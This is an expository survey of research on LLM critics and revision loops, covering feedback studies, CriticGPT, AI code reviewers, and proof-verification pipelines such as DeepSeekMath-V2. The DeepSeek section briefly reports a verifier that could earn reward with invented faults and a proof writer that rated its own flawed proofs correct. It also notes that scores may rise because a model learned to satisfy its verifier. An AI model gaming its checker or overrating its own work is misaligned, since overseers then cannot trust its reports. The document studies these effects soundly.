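Rollback should in principle be easier for a critic than a pass-or-fail verdict, because the critic only has to rank two drafts. In the clinical notes, critics were often better at ranking two notes than at flagging a single one. But the notes in each pair differed by one planted fault, whereas a revision may fix one fault and introduce another.

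### What the extra calls buy

The amount of computation a loop needs depends heavily on how it checks each draft. In the experiment on instruction following, each round with a critic took three critic calls and, if the critic found a fault, a revision. The bare instruction took one call and did about as well in the first round. Wu and colleagues' system generates five new solutions for each check, so a draft and three revisions could require 20, plus the other checks. The majority vote in their comparison used only five solutions and scored 67.5%, so part of the 12-point difference may come from the system's extra computation.

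CorrectBench reports that Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy on competition problems from 68.5% to 75.0% while using about 2.6 times as many tokens as a plain answer. But the paper counts the method as a single call to the model, although the published prompts have four stages, so the true token count may be higher. Comparing the method with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens would show whether the verification was worth the extra tokens.

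## Repair with feedback known to be correct

A repair loop can fail because the critique is wrong or because the reviser cannot use it. In the experiment with five kinds of feedback, giving two small revisers a perfect list of unmet requirements raised the share of requirements they met from 84% to only 90%. Other researchers have studied the reviser more closely by giving it feedback from an exact checker or from someone who has the right answer.

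### Eight revisions with a complete list of faults

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write texts under rules that a program can check. After each draft, the program reports every remaining violation and the model revises. The loop stops when a draft satisfies all the rules or after eight revisions. There are 480 cases of each of three kinds:

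- Exact length: the text must have a given number of words, between 10 and 500, and contain certain words or phrases, usually about four.
- Lexical: given words must appear in the text, in some cases at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional: the text must have a given number of sentences, and must also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

In this invented exact-length case, the task is to write a notice of exactly 15 words containing "members", "fees" and "Saturday".

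| | Text | Program's report |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | All members who have paid their fees may vote at the meeting in the village hall this Saturday. | 18 words, remove 3 |
| First revision | Members who have paid may vote at the meeting in the hall this Saturday. | 14 words, add 1; "fees" is missing |
| Second revision | Members who have paid fees may vote at the meeting in the hall this Saturday. | 15 words, nothing missing |

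The first revision cut four words instead of three, including a required one. The errors in the next report are easy to repair, since adding the missing word also corrects the word count. The reviser could still fail by writing "paid their fees", which brings the sentence to 16 words, or by restoring the original sentence, which would produce the original report again.

The table shows the share of cases in which selected models satisfied every rule.

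| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Average of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
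| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol rarely hit the exact length on its first draft, but it had done so in 84.3% of cases after three revisions. Extra attempts alone can't explain this, because nine separate attempts, each with a 5.2% chance of success, would produce at least one success in about 38% of cases at most. For Qwen3 14B, the same calculation gives at most 19%, which is more than its loop achieved, so the feedback may have added little beyond the effect of extra attempts.

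Complete and correct feedback can be enough for the strongest models to repair a text. The low scores may partly reflect the setup, because the researchers turned reasoning off where they could for the 12 models they ran themselves, including all the Qwen3 models in the table. Adjusting the length of a text is also an unusual skill, and a model that is bad at it might still be good at correcting a fact.

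### The same draft, different revisers

Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts in 240 exact-length cases to test whether some models finish more often only because they start from better drafts.

| Writer of the first draft | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revised | Success when another model revised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Gemma 2 9B 33.8%, Qwen3 14B 17.1%, GLM-4 9B 12.9% |
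| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | Gemma 2 9B 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | Qwen3 14B 15.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | GLM-4 9B 8.3% |

Llama was ahead by 42 to 77 percentage points regardless of where the draft came from, so most of the difference comes from how the models revise.

The researchers then looked at single revisions. They took fixed texts, varied the target so that the program requested adding or removing 1 to 50 words, and recorded how many words each model actually added or removed. They then plotted the median actual change against the requested change to get a response curve. For a perfect reviser, the two changes are always equal, so the curve is a straight line.

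The real curves varied in shape. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, a model of similar size that uses only a small part of its network at a time, the median change was zero for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, while Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of its revisions. Before instruction training, the Llama model changed the length in the right direction only 31% of the time, so training can greatly change how a model responds to the same report.

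A reviser that ignores small requests can stop just short of the target. Suppose a draft is 40 words too long, and the reviser removes half of the excess each round but makes no change when asked to remove fewer than 10 words. The excess falls to 20, then 10, then 5, and stays there.

A model with a good curve can still fail. Gemma 2 9B's median changes were fairly close to the requested ones, but it finished only 29.6% of exact-length cases. Large errors in both directions can cancel out in a median, and an edit of the right size may remove a required word. The curves were also poor predictors of edits in real loops. Giving each model its own curve reduced the average prediction error by 11% compared with using one curve for all models, but for six of the nine models, predicting no change in length was more accurate.

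### Drafts that return

Most failed loops produced an exact copy of an earlier draft. This happened in 84.8% of failures on exact length, 78.7% on lexical rules and 90.2% on compositional rules. In about 50% to 70% of failures, depending on the kind of rule, the last three drafts were identical. Other failed loops ended in a cycle, such as alternating between two drafts.

Loops with repeated drafts were much less likely to recover. Jiang and colleagues looked at exact-length loops that were still unsuccessful after four revisions. After adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other differences, they estimate that the odds of later success for a loop consisting entirely of repeats were about 5% of the odds for a loop with none. They also let 144 failed loops run for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

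Having all the earlier drafts in the conversation may encourage repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar effect in small models that use software tools. After a command failed, the models repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, although it had never been their first choice. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript, regardless of the error message's content.

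Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation by continuing loops from a repeated draft, either with the whole conversation or with only the task, the current draft and the current report. On exact length, removing the earlier dialogue raised the chance of writing something new in the next round by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Both models also moved towards the target length more often, but final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

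On other rules, with three other models, removing the dialogue sometimes made repetition more likely. This was partly because some models had repeated their first draft immediately, so removing the dialogue recreated the prompt that had just produced the copy. When the researchers excluded these cases, removing the dialogue in one task made Qwen3 14B 13 points more likely to write something new, instead of 32 points less likely. Final success barely changed in most of these tests. Old drafts can therefore keep a model repeating itself, but a model that stops repeating itself often still can't satisfy the rules.

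### Critiques written with the right answer in hand

An explanation might be more useful than a word count. *Feedback Friction*, by a separate group (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested this on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and factual questions. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer in the critique, and the model tried again, for up to ten rounds. The loop retried only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

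Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on a mathematics competition and 96.5% on the science questions in GPQA. When told only that its answer was wrong, it scored 26.7 points lower on the competition and 10.6 points lower on GPQA. The content of a critique also mattered in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), where models translated English into a formal language for rules about time. All four models scored 9.6 to 26.5 points higher with specific corrections than with an instruction to try again. In the graph-colouring experiment, by contrast, a complete list of conflicts helped no more than extra attempts.

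Every model in *Feedback Friction* stayed below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The paper tested Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning, and used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify why it never solved some questions. On four datasets, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to Claude not following good feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications in a sample.

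Some of this "resistance" may be due to a lack of knowledge. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The critique correctly rejected this answer and told the model to check the historical timeline and find the cereal that actually triggered the revolution, but it gave no fact that would point to a different crop. Llama answered wheat again, and the researchers count this as resistance.

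Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models fail to correct their answers. Even a model that knows nothing about the subject must answer a four-option question correctly by its fourth attempt if it never repeats a rejected option, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Generating 25 answers per round and discarding those already rejected improved accuracy, though it still did not reach the target. The researchers found no consistent link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also tended to get stuck on different questions.

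Sometimes the model seems to lack the skill needed for the repair. On multiplication in base 16, the feedback could show the intermediate products and hide only the final addition. No model exceeded 20% after ten rounds, although part of the shortfall came from errors in the critiques.

### Telling the reviser which requirements it missed

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies them all. The models revised their answers up to four times, either without feedback or with a list of the items they had missed.

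| Model | First answer | After revision, no feedback | After revision, missed items listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Models also improved when they received the whole checklist without being told which items they had missed. Gemini reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 48.2%. When the feedback covered only half the items, models generally satisfied those but still struggled with the rest. Knowing what to check therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

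These scores are less certain than those in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, because GPT-4.1 judged the answers and its verdicts also determined the feedback. Models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so feedback on a missed item could reveal part of the answer. *Feedback Friction* tried to prevent this by hiding the final answer, which probably explains some of the difference between the two studies.

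The table also shows that writing a good first answer and using feedback are partly separate skills. GPT-5 started ahead of Opus 4.1 but finished well behind it. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, found the same thing by comparing five separate attempts with five successive attempts that each received feedback. With feedback, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.8 points to 51.7 on one set of programming problems, but shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7 on a set of complex instructions. Some revisions ignored part of the feedback, and others dealt with all of it but broke a requirement the previous draft had met.

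### Telling the reviser where the error is

Knowing only where an error is can be enough to repair it. Tyen and colleagues collected step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. People or a program marked the first wrong step in each solution. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding that step, was right only 52.9% of the time.

To test correction separately, the researchers deleted everything from the wrong step onwards and had PaLM 2, the model that wrote the solutions, continue from there. The model often repeated the wrong step, so they sampled up to eight replacements to get a different one. This method corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%.

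Knowing where the mistake was helped considerably, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. The method also made wrong up to 11% of the answers that had been right despite a mistake in the reasoning. In simulations, the location had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the gains clearly outweighed the losses on most puzzles.

This feedback leaves the reviser with less to work out than a written critique does. PaLM 2 did not have to interpret a criticism or decide which part of its solution to keep. The wrong step was also no longer in its input, which may have made it less likely to repeat the error than if the failed draft had stayed in the conversation.

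### What a precise critique is worth

These experiments suggest that models revise well when a critique points out something they could have written anyway, and badly when the repair requires a skill or fact they lack or disturbs another part of the output. Adding a missing allergy to a clinical note is probably easy for most models, but removing exactly three words while keeping four required phrases is hard for many of them.

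The earlier calculation can include this. If a critic thinks of the defect with probability n, recognises it with probability c, and the reviser then repairs it with probability u, the repair rate is

r = n × c × u.

Here n × c is the critic's detection rate, which was 9% with the general question and 90% with the right targeted one. If u is 0.9, the targeted question raises r from about 8% to 81%. If u is 0.1, r rises only from 0.9% to 9%. The better question multiplies the repair rate by ten in both cases, but it leads to far more additional repairs when the reviser is capable.

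The formula leaves out faults that the reviser would find without feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in a set of responses without seeing the user's complaint and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without the complaint and 53% with it. The complaint helped the small model more, but the small model with the complaint still resolved fewer problems than the large model without it.

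Improving the reviser can therefore help more than improving the critic. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, varied each separately on writing tasks. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but the revised texts improved little more than with smaller critics. Given the same critique, larger revisers followed it more closely and improved the text more. A critic with 8 billion parameters, trained to write advice that a particular reviser could use, also outperformed a critic with 120 billion that lacked this training. Models did the scoring, so these results are less certain than results from an exact checker.

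Models also seem able to learn how to use feedback. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained models in simulated lessons where a teacher comments on their attempts. Training on mathematics made the models better at using feedback on programming problems, and vice versa. Before building a loop, developers can measure this skill by planting faults in some outputs, giving the reviser a correct description of each one, and counting how many faults it repairs and how many new ones it introduces.

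## Human checks of critiques: code review and mathematical proofs

In the experiments with exact checkers, the checker could score a revision without anyone judging whether the critique was true. This is rarely possible in code review or for proofs written in ordinary language. A program can run tests, but it can't decide whether a security warning is worth a developer's time or whether a step in a proof needs more justification. People have to judge whether a critique is true and worth acting on, and they can be wrong about either.

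### Planting bugs to train a critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the check and warned that a directory with a similar name could get past it, as "/safedir2" would.

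Contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to plant subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to favour bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew the bug, they could easily tell which critiques described it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automatic tests, probably because people agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with.

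To evaluate the result, contractors compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who had written each one. They rated whether a critique caught the known bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints ("nitpicks"). Some of the critiques came from other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

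On programs with planted bugs, the raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and also because some didn't know particular software libraries. They say that better human reviewers surely exist. The result for naturally occurring bugs is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives 63% as the rate at which raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

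### People and the critic together

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's but more than the unaided contractors', so the contractors evidently removed some of CriticGPT's false complaints and kept others.

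CriticGPT could also trade completeness against accuracy. A search procedure made it quote further passages and comment on them, and then chose among 28 candidate critiques by this score:

score = reward model's rating + w × number of quoted passages

A larger w gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models, because finding out would have required repeating the whole training process at each setting.

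### Precision before detection

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer that had to be useful to busy developers. It can read a project's whole code base and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code. People checked its comments on recent changes to open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the rest of the code and special training made wrong or unimportant comments less common.

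The developers deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for higher precision, the share of comments that are correct. If P is the probability that a comment is correct, they want to maximise

P × saving − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a real bug early saves developers an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making only if P, the probability that it is correct, is above 37.5%. The careful critic in the first section had a balanced accuracy of 0.80, but only 31% of its flags were correct, so these developers would lose about five minutes per flag on average. For minor bugs that save only ten minutes when caught, checking comments would save no time overall even if the critic were always right.

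When a critic scores code during a model's training, no person has to read its critiques, so Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms than they do when people read them. They advise against using the same critic for both jobs.

Detection is hard to measure in real projects because nobody has a full list of the bugs. OpenAI tested its reviewer on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out anything the earlier reviewer missed. The reviewer found more of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, but Codex's bugs may also just be harder to find. In a survey of developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI review comments were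 incomplete at least half the time.

### What developers do with the comments

Companies often measure a reviewer by how many of its comments developers act on. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a similar figure from the company Beko, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites one for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines.

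| Reviewer | What counts as success | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, all comments | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on code written by people | The author changes the code | 53% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on code written by Codex | The author changes the code | 46% |
| Copilot, open-source projects | Thread marked resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, open-source projects | Thread marked resolved | 67.2% |
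| Codex, open-source projects | Thread marked resolved | 54.8% |
| Reviewer at Beko | Comment resolved | 73.8% |
| AutoCommenter at Google | Comment resolved (estimate) | about 40% |

These rates don't show which reviewer is best. About 88% of the resolved comments by Codex and Cursor were about faults in how the program works, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or other ways to write the code, and these may be easier to accept. Developers can also close a thread without changing anything, or make a change that doesn't fix the problem.

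An unresolved comment is not necessarily wrong either. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 received any reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the developer who wrote the code had replied. In 114, the developer accepted the comment but left the thread open. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, often for reasons the reviewer could not see. In 67 (14%), the developer rejected the comment as incorrect. That percentage does not estimate how often the reviewers are wrong, because developers left most unresolved comments unanswered.

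The strongest predictor that a comment would be resolved was a suggested edit that the developer could apply directly. Long comments were resolved less often. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference for short comments with code in more than 22,000 comments by 16 tools. Ready-made edits may be more useful, but they are easier to accept without much thought.

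Developers seem more selective about whole patches. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that developers at Meta accepted 21.2% of the patches they saw that a model had written in response to human reviewers' comments. A patch could fail because the repair was bad even when the reviewer's criticism was sound.

### Generating, verifying and refining proofs

A proof in ordinary language is harder to check than code because nobody can run it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a repair loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils that requires full proofs. One model does all the work, with different prompts for solving and verifying:

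1. The solver writes a proof.
2. It rereads the proof and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier checks every step and lists the faults, without trying to fix them.
4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes any faults that do not exist.
5. The solver revises the proof, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a proof that passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

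The verifier must distinguish critical errors from gaps in justification. Its prompt gives an example of a critical error, the claim that if A > B and C > D, then A − C > B − D. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, since 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. A gap is a step that may be true but needs an argument. The verifier assumes such a step is true and checks the rest of the proof, but after a critical error it checks only the parts that do not depend on the error.

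The solver can reject a complaint, in which case the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper. This could limit the damage from false alarms compared with a simpler loop, where the solver might replace a correct step.

Huang and Yang report that the loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and failed on the sixth with all three. They did not measure the verifier's error rates, so it is unclear how often a wrong proof would pass all five checks. Their impression was that the verifier seldom missed critical errors and sometimes reported gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps.

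Models have since done better on the contest. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems that year. The 2025 work is still useful because it describes its loop in detail.

### Training a verifier not to invent faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to verify proofs instead of relying on a prompt. Mathematicians graded model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict the grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians'.

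A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right grade earns this reward in full even if the faults it lists do not exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians also grade the verifier's reports on whether the faults were real and justified the grade. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on these assessments and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct grade supported only by invented faults could earn nothing.

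The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed just as accurate. However, the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it. Independent assessments of the reports by mathematicians would be stronger evidence that the verifier reported fewer nonexistent faults.

A second check also makes repeated reading more useful. In the earlier calculation, ten independent attempts at a general question detected 61% of faulty outputs but also flagged 40% of faultless ones. If a second check kept 90% of the true complaints and removed 90% of the false ones, each attempt would detect 8.1% of faulty outputs and flag 0.5% of faultless ones. Ten attempts would then detect 57% of faulty outputs and flag only 5% of faultless ones, raising balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.76. Real attempts share mistakes,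 so the actual gain would probably be smaller.

Shao and colleagues used this idea to grade new proofs without people. Verifiers write several reports on each proof, looking for faults, and meta-verifiers decide by majority vote whether each report is valid. A proof gets the lowest grade that enough valid reports support, or a 1 if no report holds up. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians. They say the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

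Software companies can use the same arrangement with static analysers, programs that search code for possible bugs without running it and often raise false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method of using a model to check an analyser's warnings judged 93% to 94% of them correctly in an industrial dataset. This method can remove false warnings but cannot find bugs that the analyser missed.

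DeepSeek's proof writer was also trained to grade its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward was 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for honest and accurate self-assessment. A worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and soundly explains why, and 0 if the model rates it as perfect.

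### Refinement compared with repeated sampling

Mathematicians graded the final proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2. The model fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Chinese olympiad, it fully solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The whole system works very well, but these results don't show how much of the success came from criticism.

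The system started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 verifier reports on each proof. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports and wrote a revision for every pair. That makes 512 revisions per round and 8,192 over the maximum of 16 rounds. The fair comparison would be to have the same verifier pick the best of thousands of separate proofs, but Shao and colleagues do not report one.

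DeepSeek did test smaller loops on 31 problems considered for the 2024 IMO. The proofs' scores rose as the model revised them up to seven times. But the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, which the model had learned to satisfy, so they could have risen partly for reasons a mathematician would not accept.

Huang and Yang compare their loop with results from MathArena, a separate group that evaluates models. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best one. People then graded the chosen solution.

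| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Five of six is 83.3%, not the 85.7% printed in the paper. The advantage is large, but Huang and Yang ran the loop repeatedly until it produced a solution and do not report how much computation this took. They name no outside graders for the loop's proofs, though they publish the proofs in full. In early runs, they gave Gemini a hint about the method for two of the problems. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

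MathArena then ran the loop with Gemini on a 2025 contest for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%. This is better evidence because the loop's designers did not run the test, but the loop again used far more computation than Gemini alone.

Some of the gain may come from having more reasoning tokens. Gemini could use at most 32,768 of them in one call, and it almost always ran out while writing the first proof. A second call would have helped it finish even without criticism of the first. Separate attempts do not have this benefit, because each one starts from scratch. A control that let the model continue working without a verifier would show how much the criticism added.

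### Reviewing research proofs

Research proofs can depend on definitions and conventions that the text does not state. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an agent that treats each step as unproved until the agent can justify it. On 21 proofs that experts had classified as valid or invalid, the agent failed to confirm three valid ones because it lacked the knowledge that specialists take certain properties for granted. It also had trouble with flawed proofs that made false mathematical claims look rigorous. Stricter checking of each step cannot fix either problem, because both come from missing knowledge.

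Other agents divide the review into stages. *QED* (2026) first checks whether a proof addresses the right problem and has a complete structure. It checks individual steps only if the proof passes. The review prompt in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) allows the verdict "inconclusive" when the reviewer can neither confirm a proof nor find a decisive fault. Difficulty alone is not a sufficient reason for that verdict. This option could prevent some false alarms, since a critic that must choose between valid and invalid may reject a correct proof just because it cannot confirm it.

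*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) uses a program to confirm that a proof in the formal language Lean establishes the stated theorem, and a separate reviewing model to look for misunderstandings of the problem. The review matters because a correct formal proof is of no use if the formal statement is wrong.

Expert judgment is still the standard for proofs in ordinary language. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), researchers evaluated the proof system Aletheia by asking experts whether its proofs would be publishable after minor revisions. Consulting more models does not remove the need for expert checks. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a system that can ask several other models for help when it is stuck. It had the best result on the test, solving six or seven of the ten problems, but the models sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges and still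 gave a wrong answer.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

A critic has even more to search in a scientific paper. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. A model listed each paper's main claims and altered the text so that one of them no longer held. The researchers then discarded errors that seemed too easy, including any that a new session of the same model could find, which left 713 altered papers. Five models read these and listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, most serious first.

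| Critic | Error in first passage | Error in first three | Error in any of up to ten | Average passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 found the most errors, partly because it returned the most passages. If each success came from one passage, only about 4% to 5% of the passages returned by each of the five critics contained a planted error. A human reviewer using GPT-5 would have to read about 22 passages to find one planted error. Some of the other passages may contain real errors from the original papers, so the share of false complaints could be below 95%. The test included no unaltered papers, which would have helped measure false alarms.

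The planted errors are also harder than average. Only 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote survived the filters and the conversion to a readable document, compared with 32% of Gemini's. We therefore can't use the low detection rates to estimate how many ordinary errors a critic would miss. The rates do seem to measure what they are meant to, since people judged 110 of 118 sampled planted errors to be valid scientific errors. The automatic scoring also agreed with human annotators on 246 of the 253 verdicts where the annotators agreed with each other.

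All five critics were asked to find errors, not to write a general review. In an earlier study that Xi and colleagues cite, GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked specifically for errors. Even so, a request for errors doesn't specify which claim or passage to check. The results from *FLAWS* suggest that most of the difficulty of a general question remains, at least when the paper is long and the error is subtle.

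### Grading a critique by the correction it leads to

An answer key makes it easy to check a critic's verdict but not its critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge critiques from an existing test that scored only verdicts.

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Nearly a third of the critiques that reached a correct verdict were poor, so the existing test would have overrated them. It would also have rejected many good critiques that reached a wrong final verdict.

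They instead have the critic write a corrected solution after its critique, and compare the new answer with the key. This measures the skill used in a repair loop, but a model can score well by ignoring the flawed solution and solving the problem again. They tried to prevent this with their prompt and a later check. The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. In the last column, half of the solutions were already correct.

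| Model | Solving the question directly | After criticising its own solution | After criticising another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Tang and colleagues compare the last column with 50%, the score for leaving every solution unchanged, and all five models score higher than that. But Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o would have done better still by answering the question themselves instead of working from the other model's solution. A critique can therefore improve on the original answer and still be less useful than a new attempt.

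Only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gained from criticising its own work. Some of the gain may come from fixing badly formatted first answers. On one set of fairly easy science questions, it rose from 68.1% when answering directly to 87.5% after self-criticism, while the other four models scored at least 86% directly. These models all date from 2024, so the scoring method is more relevant now than the ranking.

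### How a false critique gets past a reader

A false critique can be convincing because most of what it says is true. Suppose the club's secretary has the correct formula, V → P, and a critic writes, "The arrow is reversed. Payment is the condition for voting, and the condition goes on the left." Payment is a condition for voting, and in many sentences the condition goes on the left. But the rule makes payment necessary, not sufficient, so here it belongs on the right. A secretary who is unsure about "only if" could easily accept the correction and change the formula to P → V, which is the original mistake.

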